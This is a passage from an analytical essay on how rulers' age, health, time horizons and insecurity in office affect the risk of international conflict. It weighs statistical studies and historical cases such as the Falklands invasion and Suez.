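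A leader has more reason to worry about what happens after his death if he has weakened every institution that could manage the succession. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with a strong party or another established way of choosing a successor. Even if the regime survives, it may not protect his family or his chosen successor. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the Communist Party stayed in power, but Mao's widow was soon arrested and his chosen successor lost power to Deng Xiaoping.

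Naming an heir could ease a ruler's worry about the succession, but most autocrats avoid it because the heir might gather supporters and take over early. An analyst should therefore ask whether the ruler has a child or a party he trusts. A ruler who has neither may act as if little after his death matters, even though his regime will probably outlive him.

### How the estimates go wrong

Leaders have good reasons to hide illness. François Mitterrand kept his advanced prostate cancer secret and remained president of France until his term ended in 1995, although his doctor had concluded months earlier that he could no longer do the job. Boris Yeltsin won re-election in July 1996 and waited until September to announce that he needed a heart operation. According to The Moscow Times' *Before Putin, a String of Unhealthy Russian Leaders* (2012), he was the first Russian leader to admit publicly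 to major health problems. In such cases the analyst knows less than the leader and will tend to overestimate the leader's time horizon.

Democracies with a free press have the same problem. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that Joe Biden's aides concealed signs of apparent cognitive decline. A faltering debate performance in 2024 effectively ended his chance of another term. Before that debate, an estimate based on his doctors' public statements and the electoral calendar would have given him a fair chance of four more years in office.

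A leader can also misjudge how long he will live or stay in office. Robert Mugabe was preparing to stand for re-election at 94 when Zimbabwe's army forced him out in November 2017. Prospect argues that strongmen come to believe the state will fail without them, and that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, all then in their seventies, showed no sign of accepting that their time would end. A leader's speeches and plans may therefore predict his choices better than an accurate life table. If he is starting projects that will take twenty years, he may not think he has only ten years left.

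Foreign governments make their own estimates, often from a few meetings. In *More than a Number* (2023), Byun and Carson use declassified documents to compare American views of three ageing leaders in Cold War Asia: Syngman Rhee of South Korea, and Mao and his premier Zhou Enlai in China. They argue that officials judged a leader harshly if he showed signs of senility in person, while one who proved alert could overturn their low expectations. These impressions affected whether Washington dealt with the leader directly or tried to bypass him. Three cases cannot show how often such judgements are wrong, but a government that mistakes a healthy rival for a dying one may wait for his successor instead of offering him a settlement that would make a gamble unnecessary.

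## Weighing the evidence on leaders' age

A life table converts a leader's age into an estimate of how long he has left to live. Age might also change how he behaves, for example by making him calmer or more anxious about how people will remember him. Political scientists have therefore looked for a direct link between leaders' ages and their countries' conflicts. Older leaders are associated with more conflict in some studies and less in others.

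### The case that older leaders are more dangerous

In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), Horowitz, McDermott and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were more likely both to start militarized disputes and to escalate them. The link was strongest in mixed regimes and weaker in democracies. In personalist regimes, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as the ruler aged.

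Horowitz and colleagues explained the general pattern partly by time horizons. They suggested that an older leader has less time to build a legacy and so accepts risks he would otherwise avoid.

The number of pairings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A leader is the same age in every pairing in a given year, so the number of different leaders limits how much a study can show about age. *Why Leaders Fight* reached the same conclusion about age, but it adds little independent support because Horowitz and Stam also wrote that book, with Ellis, and it covers nearly the same period.

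Scholars also cite Bak and Palmer (2010) for this view, but that study examined which leaders become targets of disputes. It tested Joe Biden's remark that foreign leaders would challenge Barack Obama early in his presidency. According to *The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Calin and Prins, 2015), Bak and Palmer found that a leader of 70 was 26% more likely to be targeted than a leader of 40. They argued that challengers threaten leaders they expect to give way. If so, the result reflects how other governments judge older leaders, and an old leader who attracts threats need not be a gambler himself.

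In *Does Experience Matter?*, Potter (2007) found that the United States became less likely to be in an international crisis the longer an administration had been in office. He described this as partly at odds with the worldwide finding that leaders' age matters but their experience does not. He attributed the difference to peculiarities of the American case and to different definitions of conflict.

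Calin and Prins found more disputes under older American presidents between 1918 and 2001. Their basic estimates imply that being ten years older nearly doubles a new president's odds of a dispute with a given country. The increase falls to about 40% after four years in office and disappears after eight. The result is weaker for disputes that the United States started, because age no longer had a statistically significant effect on them when Calin and Prins used a method that accounts for similarity between consecutive years.

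The study also covers only 16 presidents. Its margins of error account for similarity within each pair of countries, but not for every pair sharing the same president in a given year, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. By Calin and Prins's count, Eisenhower, who left office at 70, and Kennedy, who took office at 43, both averaged about three and a half disputes a year. Eisenhower had 28 in eight years, and Kennedy had 10 in less than three.

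### The case that older leaders are safer

Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion for democracies. They used the close-election design, studying narrowly won elections for national leader in which the candidates were at least ten years apart in age.

The researcher orders the elections by the older candidate's margin of victory, which is negative if he lost. A candidate who wins by 20 points probably suits the mood of the country, and the same mood might affect the chance of war. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the result depends more on accidents such as the weather on polling day. The researcher therefore estimates the rate of conflict among countries where the older candidate barely won and the rate among countries where he barely lost. The difference between the two rates is the estimated effect of electing the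 older candidate.

This works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the point where the older candidate starts to win. Bertoli and Hazlett (2025) describe ways to check this in *Seeing Like a District*. One is to see whether one type of candidate won a suspiciously large share of the closest races, which might indicate manipulation. Another is to compare the two groups of countries on population, income and political history before the election, since luck should have made them similar.

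Bertoli and colleagues found that countries where the older candidate barely won were much less likely to engage in military conflict than countries where the younger candidate barely won. The effect was much larger both in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature and in more consolidated democracies. They suggest that a leader's traits matter more when the leader has more influence over foreign policy and a safer hold on office. They report that their sample is fairly representative of democracies in general.

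The direction of this result deserves more trust than its size. Suppose a study compared 40 narrow wins by older candidates with 40 narrow losses, each followed by a four-year term. If the average leader has a 1% chance of starting an international crisis in a year, each group should produce between one and two crises, and a single extra crisis would completely change the comparison. Militarized disputes are more common than crises, which helps, but the number of close national elections between candidates of very different ages is limited. When events are scarce, an estimate usually has to be large to stand out from chance, so the estimates that do stand out tend to be exaggerated.

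Another close-election study concluded that winning a close race for governor adds five to ten years to an American politician's life. The result was statistically significant, and the study described it as robust. A post on a statistics blog, *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), still rejected it, citing common sense, experience with similar research and statistical reasons. The study of close American elections that Clarke and colleagues cite put the winners' advantage at about one year.

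### Why the two results might differ

If voters turn to older leaders when they expect trouble, the danger will make age look more harmful than it is. Suppose a fifth of elections take place under threat, and the yearly risk of conflict is 10% for countries under threat and 2% for others. Suppose also that voters choose the older candidate 70% of the time when they feel threatened and 40% of the time otherwise.

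| | Under older leaders | Under younger leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries under threat | 30% | 11% |
| Yearly risk of conflict if age has no effect | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Yearly risk if older leaders cut it by a quarter | 3.3% | 2.9% |

In the second row, older leaders behave exactly like younger ones, but a simple comparison would make them look about 50% more dangerous. In the last row, they have a calming influence but still look more dangerous. A close-election study avoids this mistake because threatened countries should be equally common among the narrow wins and the narrow losses.

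Some experimental evidence suggests that voters behave this way. In *The General Age of Leadership*, Spisak (2012) showed 145 volunteers pairs of computer-made faces and asked which person they would choose as president. They preferred older faces when he described a war and younger faces when he described peace between nations. In August 2008 he repeated the experiment with 224 people, using photographs of Barack Obama and John McCain that he had blended with a younger or an older face. In the war scenario people tended to choose the older face, whichever candidate it resembled.

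These volunteers were in their early twenties on average and knew nothing about the candidates except their faces. The younger man easily won the real election that November, while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Spisak's experiments make the explanation plausible but cannot show that it accounts for a pattern in disputes going back to 1875.

Voters' fears also don't explain the differences between regimes well. If they produced the whole pattern, it should be strongest in democracies, where voters have the most say, but Horowitz and colleagues found it strongest in mixed regimes. Perhaps ruling parties and officers also turn to older men in dangerous times, or perhaps older leaders in mixed regimes really take more risks. Evidence from close elections cannot settle this, because it covers only countries where the loser accepts the result.

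The studies also define "older" differently. Horowitz and colleagues asked what happens as leaders' ages rise, while Bertoli and colleagues asked whether the winner was older than his opponent. A 57-year-old who beats a 45-year-old counts as older and a 68-year-old who beats an 80-year-old counts as younger, so the close-election result doesn't show how eighty-year-olds in particular behave. If the risk of conflict rises until some age and then falls, both studies could be right about the leaders they cover.

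For democracies, the close-election study deserves more weight because it deals with the most obvious way the older research could be wrong. It offers no evidence against the older finding in mixed regimes. There is no disagreement about personalist regimes, where Horowitz and colleagues also found less conflict as the ruler aged.

### What else comes with an older candidate

Luck in a close election decides which candidate governs, but it doesn't affect how old either candidate is. The older candidate may also be richer, more experienced or better known abroad, so the estimated effect of age may include the effects of these other traits. Bertoli and Hazlett make this point about every study of this kind, including the one on age, which Bertoli co-wrote. In their hypothetical example, researchers use close elections between college graduates and non-graduates to estimate the effect of a degree.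 The degree itself has little effect, but graduates differ from other candidates in ways that matter a great deal, so the estimate is about five times as large as the degree's actual effect.

Researchers often blur the distinction. Bertoli and Hazlett found 28 close-election studies of politicians' characteristics published in three leading political science journals since 2020. Seventeen of them described their results inconsistently, sometimes as the effect of electing a certain kind of person and sometimes as the effect of the characteristic itself.

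Leaders' age may be correlated with their party. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019), in *Is There a War Party?*, applied the same design to presidential elections and found that electing right-wing candidates made states more aggressive. Electing candidates from a challenger party made countries much more likely to start disputes, especially in the new leader's first year. If the younger candidate is usually the challenger, some of the extra conflict under younger winners may come from the change of party. If older candidates lean to the right, however, the calming effect of age is larger than it looks.

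The political scientist John Marshall has pointed out that a candidate whom voters see as having a handicap needs some other advantage to come close to winning. If voters worry about electing a man of 78, those who reach a close race may be unusually steady or trusted on foreign policy. Older winners would then be calmer than most people their age. Bertoli and Hazlett agree that this makes it harder to say why less conflict follows when the older candidate wins, or whether the same would be true after a landslide, but they deny that it undermines the estimate for close elections.

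Whether any of this matters depends on the question. Readers can use the result as it stands to judge what to expect if a candidate of 75 narrowly beats one of 50, because the winner's other traits come with his age. But the study compares different people rather than following them as they age, so it does not show whether a president will become more cautious between 70 and 80.

### Temperament and time horizon

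Age could reduce conflict because older people are less aggressive, or because they have less time left. Bertoli and colleagues emphasise aggression, citing research that older adults are less likely to shout or call people names in a quarrel and more likely to walk away. Crime also drops steeply from late adolescence through young adulthood and keeps falling from people's forties and fifties into their sixties and seventies.

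The fall in crime with age is weak evidence about how leaders decide on war. Most of it comes before the age at which people govern countries, and those who win the competition for high office may not be typical of their age group. Spisak raises the possibility that high-status leaders escape the usual decline in testosterone.

Bertoli and colleagues also mention Franz Josef of Austria, who broke with Russia during the Crimean War when he was 23, against the advice of the 80-year-old Prince Metternich. They blame this mistake for the rivalry in the Balkans that led to the First World War. But in 1914, at 83, Franz Josef approved the attack on Serbia that set off that war, so his life is poor evidence that leaders grow more careful with age.

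We can use the value-of-office formula to gauge how much of the close-election result a short office horizon could explain. For two male candidates for the same office, aged 65 and 75, we add the life table's risks of death to Chiozza and Goemans's 17% yearly chance that a democratic leader loses office. With a discount rate of 2%, office is worth about 4.8 years of benefit to the younger man and 4.5 to the older one. A gap that small can hardly explain a large difference in conflict.

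Their life horizons differ much more, at 18 years for the younger man and 11 for the older. That difference could affect how they weigh a disaster that would reach them in retirement, but it should make the older man more willing to risk one. The calm under older winners is therefore more likely to come from something else, perhaps temperament or experience.

The 2005 result is also hard to interpret. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a short horizon pushes an older leader towards risk, but it makes some gambles more attractive and others less, depending on when the gains and losses arrive. The data combine disputes of both kinds, so we cannot tell from a rise or fall in their number whether horizons are responsible.

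Separating the effect of time horizon from that of temperament would require comparing leaders of the same age who differ in how long they expect to live. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith came close to this when they compared foreseeable and unforeseeable deaths, but they were studying overthrow rather than conflict. None of the studies of age and conflict isolates time horizon in this way, and none isolates temperament.

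### Ageing dictators and the economy

Research on dictators' economies comes closer to testing the effect of time horizons. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) put Olson's argument about the stationary bandit in mathematical form. The dictator in their model has to spread his country's resources over his reign and may die or fall from power at any time. When either risk rises, he has less reason to leave resources for later, and the economy grows more slowly.

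They tested the model on dictators from 116 countries and found that growth slowed as dictators aged, as the model predicts. Their statistical method removes the effects of everything that stays constant about a country or an individual dictator, and of whatever affected all countries in a given year. A dictator's lifelong greed, for example, therefore cannot explain the result. This is an advantage over the close-election study, which compares different people.

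Factors other than the time horizon could also explain the result. An ageing dictator may lose energy or judgement, or stop listening to advisers. His time in power also grows as he ages, and long rule might itself damage an economy, although Jong-A-Pin and Mierau report that the result holds when they account for tenure.

If a shorter time horizon causes the slower growth under an ageing dictator, that growth is evidence that he discounts the future. An analyst still has to work out whether this makes him more or less likely to gamble in a particular case.

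### Opponents who wait for the dictator to die

A ruler's age can also affect what his opponents do. *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014) argues that opponents of an old dictator have less reason to rebel because they can wait for him to die. Someone who may see a dangerous rebellion as his only hope against a dictator of 50 could reasonably wait if the dictator were 80.

Magni Berton and Panel compare this to the papacy. Nobody can vote a pope out, but since 1503 cardinals have elected popes at an average age of 64, and the average pope has reigned for ten years. Electing old men limits the damage if the cardinals choose badly.

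If the argument is right, age should matter only where a leader's death is the main way to get a new government. In a democracy people can wait for the next election. A ruling party or a military junta can replace its leader, and in a monarchy the opposition gains little from the king's death because his son will take over. Magni Berton and Panel tested this on data from 149 countries between 1946 and 2001, with 171 outbreaks of internal conflict. They left out separatist wars, which are not necessarily about who runs the central government. Older leaders faced a lower risk of civil war in dictatorships with weak institutions, but not in democracies or in dictatorships with a regular way of controlling and replacing the leader. The published version, *Alternation through Death* (2018), also reports the difference between dictatorships and democracies in data on 160 countries from 1960 to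 2008.

This seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who found that a dictator's approaching death makes his overthrow more likely. But their argument is mainly about insiders, who have privileges to protect, whereas outsiders have nothing to lose by waiting. A dictator may therefore face fewer outside rebels when he is old but healthy, and more inside plotters when he is visibly sick.

Fewer rebels would mean less need to gamble for resurrection, which could be one reason Horowitz and colleagues found less conflict under older personalist rulers. Another may be that reckless dictators rarely reach old age in office, so the older ones were careful all along. If so, a careful dictator will not become more careful as he ages.

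### Old rebels and the hope of a settlement

Rebel leaders often stay in charge for decades, and their time horizons matter for how civil wars end. *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars* (Silverman, Acosta and Huang, 2023) studied leaders active between 1980 and 2011. Young leaders were the most likely to suffer military defeat, middle-aged ones to win outright, and elderly ones to reach a negotiated settlement. Young leaders were also the most likely to use terrorism.

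Silverman and colleagues explain the settlements partly by leaders' time horizons. Rebels are usually weaker than the government they fight, so victory takes a long time if it comes at all. An elderly leader who wants to leave his people something before he dies therefore has a reason to compromise. But Silverman and colleagues also cite evidence that older people are better at seeing the other side of a dispute and finding terms both sides can accept. Here too, temperament and time horizon would both favor settlement, and the study cannot separate their effects.

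Age can't be assumed to have a linear effect. Middle-aged rebels were the most likely to win, and a researcher who compared only older rebels with younger ones might miss this.

Unlike a rebel, a president with a large army may believe that he can win a war within months, in which case an early victory could serve his legacy as well as an early settlement. Still, the study shows that men who are short of time and care about their legacy will sometimes use their remaining time to make peace.

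### Whether old leaders hurry for a legacy

Popular commentary usually assumes that old leaders are more willing to gamble. In *No Country for Old Men?*, Kellerman discusses a *Financial Times* column by Janan Ganesh, who described the world as run by "old men in a hurry". Ganesh argues that old leaders have little time to make their mark and won't spend decades in retirement living with the consequences of a disaster. The idea is appealing because several of the most powerful leaders are older than Ronald Reagan was when he became president at 69.

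Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and it combines two claims that need separate evidence. The claim about retirement follows from an older leader having fewer years left, but only for consequences that would take years to reach him. A war that goes wrong within months will hurt him at 80 as surely as at 50. The claim about making a mark depends on what he wants to be remembered for. Silverman and colleagues name Ho Chi Minh and Yitzhak Rabin as elderly peacemakers, and an invasion would not help a leader who hopes to be remembered like Rabin.

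The statistical evidence gives the hypothesis mixed support at best. The 2005 study supports it in general but contradicts it for personalist regimes, where a ruler has the most freedom to pursue a private ambition. The close-election study is evidence against it in democracies. Calin and Prins found that age had no effect on conflict in a president's second term, when an older president who is eager to act should be running out of time.

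Some leaders may still fit the description. An analyst can look for a ruler who sets deadlines within his own likely lifetime, compares himself to conquerors, or has already rejected a peaceful achievement that was within reach. Without such signs, a leader's age is not evidence that he is in a hurry.

### How far to adjust for age

No published figure can be applied directly to a particular leader, so the sizes suggested here are matters of judgement. When two candidates in a democracy are at least ten years apart in age, the best evidence supports modestly lowering the estimated chance that the older one would start an international crisis. A cut of about a quarter, from an average leader's 1% a year to about 0.75%, follows the direction of the close-election result without relying on its size. The cut could be larger if the older candidate's party will control the legislature. It should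 be close to zero if the candidates are nearly the same age, or when estimating how a sitting leader will change as he grows older.

In a personalist regime, old age is at most a weak reason to expect caution. The evidence is correlational, and careful rulers may simply be more likely to stay in power into old age. Lowering the estimated chance of a gamble by a tenth would be enough to account for age, and almost any specific information about the ruler should outweigh that adjustment. Age would have been a poor guide to Vladimir Putin's decision to order the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when he was 69 and had dominated Russia for more than two decades.

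Under either kind of regime, the analyst should avoid counting age twice. The hazard already includes the risk of death, so any further adjustment should cover only temperament and other age-related traits.

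## Weighing the evidence on an insecure hold on office

In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans tested whether leaders who are about to lose office are more likely to start an international crisis, as they should be if insecure leaders gamble for resurrection. They found that between 1919 and 1992, leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk.

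Their later work explains part of this by treating regular and forcible removal as separate risks.

### The result that contradicted the theory

The 2003 study covered 1,505 leaders of 162 countries, but missing data reduced the main estimates to 1,364 leaders. Each observation was one leader in one year, which separates leaders who held the same office in the same year. For example, the United States had two presidents in 1953, and the study attributes that year's crisis with Guatemala to Eisenhower, not Truman.

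Many scholars had expected insecure leaders to be more dangerous than secure ones. A leader in trouble might start a conflict abroad, known as a diversionary war, to distract people or make them rally round him. Even if nobody rallies, he might gamble on a victory. The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson argued instead that leaders fight when they could stay in office after a defeat, because a popular leader may survive a failure that would bring down an unpopular one.

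A crisis can change a leader's hold on office, so simply comparing how secure leaders were with whether they started crises could mislead in either direction. If crises often brought down the leaders who started them, the danger of losing office would seem to have driven those leaders to fight. If crises made leaders popular, leaders who had been at risk of losing office would look secure after starting one.

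Chiozza and Goemans therefore estimated both effects together. They first used facts such as the type of regime, economic growth and the number of neighbouring states to predict each leader's risk of losing office and his risk of starting a crisis. They then tested whether the predicted risk of losing office helped to explain who started crises, and whether the predicted risk of a crisis helped to explain who lost office. Their estimates of the yearly chance of starting a crisis were:

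| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

The estimates also suggest that democracies started fewer crises because their leaders were easier to remove. Overall, a democratic leader had about a 0.7% chance of starting one in a given year, compared with 1.4% for an autocrat. But there was no clear difference between democratic and autocratic leaders who faced the same risk of losing office.

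The study found no sign that people rally round a leader who is heading for a crisis. Leaders whose circumstances made a crisis more likely were also more likely to lose office. Winning did help leaders stay in office. An autocrat's yearly chance of losing office was 6.8% at peace, 2.9% after a victory and 5.8% after a defeat. For a democratic leader, the figures were 16.8%, 8.6% and 14.9%.

These numbers, in which victory halves the danger and defeat adds nothing to it, may understate the risk of fighting for an insecure leader. Leaders choose their fights, and those whom defeat would have ruined probably stayed at peace. The ones who fought and lost may therefore have been unusually able to survive defeat, and an insecure leader would be unwise to assume that he could too.

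Besides making a doubtful assumption about leaders' age, Chiozza and Goemans assumed at first that the outcome of one conflict doesn't directly affect whether a leader starts another. When they dropped this second assumption, the estimated effect of insecurity fell by half but remained statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Whether rivals avoid insecure leaders

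An insecure leader might want a conflict but not get the opportunity. In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that other states were less likely to challenge a leader the higher his risk of losing office. They reasoned that a leader who would gain at home from a fight can credibly demand more in negotiations. His rivals would therefore expect to gain less from confronting him and to face a greater risk of war, so they would avoid challenging him.

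This could lead the statistics to understate insecure leaders' willingness to gamble. If neighbours avoid quarrels with a desperate ruler, he has fewer chances to turn one into a crisis, and he will appear in the data as an insecure leader who stayed at peace. But the explanation is incomplete, because a ruler can attack without being provoked. The same study found that the risk of becoming a target had no detectable effect on a leader's hold on office. This counts against the argument, because rivals should fear an insecure leader only if a confrontation would strengthen him at home.

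### Separating elections from coups

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans found that international conflict barely affects a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly affects his risk of forcible removal. Voters judge a leader on many things besides war. Winston Churchill lost the 1945 election after victory in Europe, and George H. W. Bush lost in 1992 after winning the Gulf War.

Army officers have more at stake. Defeat often leads to a reorganisation of the armed forces. This can end the careers of officers who performed badly, so they may seize power to prevent it. Victory brings the army prestige and a stronger claim on the budget. It also makes a coup harder to organise, because soldiers are less likely to believe that others will join a plot against a successful leader.

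Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), used this distinction to revise their earlier result. They studied 342 international crises between 1919 and 2003 and estimated the effects of the two risks separately. For autocrats, the yearly chance of starting a crisis was:

| Kind of removal | When the risk is low | When the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.11% | 0.39% |
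| Forcible | 6.88% | 9.11% |

The changes within each row matter more than the levels, because the levels depend on what else one assumes about the leader. A high risk of regular removal makes an autocrat about one-tenth as likely to start a crisis, while a high risk of forcible removal makes him about a third more likely to start one.

Chiozza and Goemans call the first pattern peace through insecurity. A leader who expects to retire safely could end up in exile or prison if he fights and loses. Winning would do little to keep him in office if voters or party colleagues want him gone for other reasons.

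They give two reasons why a leader who fears a coup or revolt might fight. In "fighting for survival", the conflict itself weakens his domestic enemies, because he can send disloyal officers to the front or attack a neighbour that shelters rebels. In "gambling for survival", he needs to win, and truncated punishment leaves him little to lose by trying.

Goemans gives Idi Amin of Uganda as an example of a ruler who used war against his own army. In 1978 the economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After a suspicious car accident injured his vice-president, who also commanded the armed forces, the vice-president's supporters in two elite regiments revolted. Amin crushed the revolt, the survivors fled to Tanzania, and he sent troops across the border after them. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting. Tanzanian commanders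 concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies to look like battle casualties. Tanzania then invaded Uganda, and Amin fled into exile in April 1979.

A leader can fight a war to stay in office even when he has little chance of winning it, as long as he can stop it in time. An analyst who looks only at the military balance would miss this motive. Troop movements that make little sense against the foreign enemy, such as sending the least loyal units first, may be a better sign of it.

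### What the statistics cannot rule out

The evidence that insecurity in office leads to peace is stronger than the evidence that fear of a coup leads to war, because the estimated effect is much larger. In a simple comparison of two groups, about 120 leader-years in each would be enough to distinguish a 4.11% chance from a 0.39% chance at the usual level of statistical significance. Distinguishing 6.88% from 9.11% would take more than 1,100 in each. Because crises are rare, a few more cases could change the estimate of the smaller effect a good deal.

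Some third factor might also cause both the danger at home and the conflict abroad. A brutal ruler makes enemies who want to overthrow him, and he may be just as brutal towards neighbouring states. A hostile neighbour may arm a ruler's opponents, which raises the risk of a revolt and gives him a reason to attack whether or not he fears losing office. Statistical controls for wealth or regime type would not remove either problem.

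Researchers cannot observe how much danger a leader thinks he is in. They estimate it from facts such as economic growth and time in office, but a ruler who has just uncovered a plot knows far more. An imprecise measure usually makes a real effect look smaller, so the true effect of fearing a coup might be larger than the estimated third. But it might be close to zero if the measure mainly picks out violent countries.

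To estimate how conflict affects each kind of removal, Chiozza and Goemans assumed that a leader's risk of forcible removal is independent of his risk of regular removal. This may be wrong, because officers have little reason to overthrow a president who will probably lose the next election. Tests on all leaders together did not reject the assumption, but many tests on smaller groups did, including every test of one type for rich countries. Such tests can contradict each other, so they are a reason for caution but do not prove the results wrong.

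### How much the outcome changes the leader's fate

A leader's insecurity matters less if winning or losing a war would make little difference to him. Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that a leader will concede more to avoid war if the outcome has little effect on his hold on office and if losing office would not be a disaster for him.

A simplified calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Let b be the amount by which victory rather than defeat raises a leader's chance of staying in office. Let D be the difference between what office is worth to him and what life afterwards is worth, and let k be the cost of fighting to him personally. If his chance of staying in office rises steadily with the share of the disputed prize he gets, he will accept less than the share he could expect from war. The most he will give up is

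largest concession = k / (b × D).

Suppose office is worth 100 to two leaders and each would lose 3 by fighting. The first expects a retirement worth 40 if he loses office, so D is 60, and victory would raise his chance of staying in office by 20 percentage points. He would give up to 25% of the prize to avoid war. The second expects prison, which is worth nothing to him, so D is 100, and victory would raise his chance of staying by 50 points. He would give up only 6% of the prize.

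Two leaders can find a peaceful settlement even if they disagree somewhat about who would win a war, as long as their hold on office depends little on the outcome and they would fare well after losing office. They have much less room for error if defeat is likely to remove them and they would fare badly afterward. Debs and Goemans use this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, since they find that democratic leaders' hold on office depends less on the outcome of a war and that these leaders fare better after losing office. They also report that the theory correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime take part in more wars.

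The evidence on b is less consistent than the evidence on life after office. In the 2003 estimates, the difference between victory and defeat changed a democrat's yearly chance of losing office by about 6 percentage points, and an autocrat's by only 3. Those figures are for international crises, most of which stop short of war, and they combine regular and forcible removal. Debs and Goemans's explanation therefore holds only if defeat in war is far more dangerous for an autocrat than defeat in a crisis.

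In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model, by contrast, the long-serving autocrat is the one who can survive a bad result. The two views are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between autocrats. A new ruler whose officers may be disloyal may depend heavily on the result to stay in office, while one with a tested inner circle may hardly depend on it. An analyst therefore cannot judge how much a leader's survival depends on the result just from knowing that he is an autocrat.

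### Autocrats who have been in power for years

Valenzuela Correa and Smith looked for this difference in data on 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. They recorded whether each leader's country started a militarized dispute in each month the leader was in office. New leaders of democracies and non-democracies started disputes at similar rates, but the rates diverged as leaders stayed in power.

Their estimates imply that a non-democratic leader who has governed for ten years is about 43% more likely than a new one to start a dispute in a given month, and about 68% more likely to start a violent dispute. A democratic leader who has governed for ten years is about 26% less likely than a new democratic leader to start a dispute, and about 43% less likely to start a violent one.

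The decline among democrats is the weaker finding, because it was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level when Valenzuela Correa and Smith adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in a given year. The rise among non-democrats remained significant. By the same estimates, a non-democratic ruler's chance of starting a dispute peaks after about eleven years in power and then declines. A ruler in his twentieth year is only about 19% more likely to start one than a new ruler.

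This helps explain an apparent contradiction with the research on age. Horowitz and colleagues found less conflict as personalist rulers grew older, but a ruler's age and time in office rise together. If disputes become more common during a ruler's first decade in office and less common later, both findings could be true. The findings also cover different groups, because Valenzuela Correa and Smith's non-democracies include mixed regimes and autocracies run by parties, juntas and kings.

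Time in office is only an indirect measure of security. Rulers who last ten years may differ from those who fall in their second year, perhaps because they were more aggressive from the beginning. Valenzuela Correa and Smith also did not test their model's prediction that leaders in serious danger of removal will gamble, and they had no reliable measure of what leaders expected. Their results support the idea that secure autocrats feel free to start disputes, but provide little evidence about how desperate ones behave.

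### Three decisions

The Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 comes closest to gambling for survival. General Leopoldo Galtieri had become president the previous December by forcing out another general. The economy was shrinking and inflation was over 100% a year. The armed forces had killed thousands of people, so handing power to civilians might lead to trials. On 30 March the police broke up a large union protest in Buenos Aires, and three days later Argentine troops landed on the islands. Cheering crowds filled the city's main square. Goemans lists the war among those that leaders started to prevent a coup.

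Britain retook the islands in June, and Galtieri's fellow officers removed him within days. But the junta had begun planning the invasion months before the protest, and it did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. The generals may have thought the invasion was fairly safe, which would make this a case of bad judgement as much as desperation. Many Argentines who had no office to lose also wanted the islands.

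Menachem Begin was in a very different position in June 1981, when he ordered an air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor three weeks before an Israeli election. If he lost, he could expect to lead the opposition or retire in peace. *Peace through Insecurity* would lead us to expect caution from him. The strike succeeded, and his party won about 10,000 more votes than its main rival. Valenzuela Correa and Smith describe the strike as a successful gamble.

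Factors other than the election could also explain the timing. Begin's cabinet had approved an attack in principle the previous October, the reactor was nearing completion, and he feared that a Labour government would not order the strike. A leader who expects to leave office may hurry to do something he believes in before a successor can refuse to do it. This motive is easy to mistake for gambling for resurrection, but he need not believe that the action will save his job. The motive should also be strongest when he and his likely successor disagree about the action.

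Anthony Eden had even less to gain at home from joining France and Israel in the attack on Egypt in 1956. His party had won an election the year before, and the next was not due until 1960. Critics in his own party thought him weak, but he did not risk prison if they forced him out. He compared Egypt's president, Nasser, to the dictators of the 1930s and believed that Britain had to stop him. He resigned in January 1957, citing his health, and lived for another twenty years, eventually as a member of the House of Lords.

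Eden's decision fits Valenzuela Correa and Smith's point that a leader may value a dispute for its own sake. It also shows that a safe retirement does not make every leader cautious. But two elected leaders who took risks don't refute a statistical tendency. Historians write about Suez and the reactor because the leaders acted, and they rarely write about the many prime ministers who were losing popularity and started no conflict.

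### Making retirement safe

If some leaders fight because they fear what will happen to them after they are removed, a safer life after office should make them less likely to fight. One way to offer this is to reward leaders for leaving. The Sudanese-born businessman Mo Ibrahim set up a prize worth $5 million, paid over ten years, for elected African leaders who governed well and left office when their term ended. Nobody won the regular prize in most years from 2007 to 2020, but six leaders did receive it, including Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia.

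There is little reason to think that the prize has prevented many gambles. Its winners had governed well enough to expect a peaceful retirement anyway. A ruler who has stolen hundreds of millions will not give up power for five million, and money cannot protect him from a successor who wants him in prison. The prize may still help an honest president of a poor country who worries about how he will live after leaving office.

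Immunity from prosecution addresses the fear more directly, but a leader has to believe it will last. On the day Boris Yeltsin resigned in 1999, Vladimir Putin signed a decree protecting him, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed until his death in 2007. Argentina's generals passed an amnesty for themselves in 1983, and the elected congress annulled it within months. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler who has followed these cases will trust a friendly successor more than a law or a foreign host.

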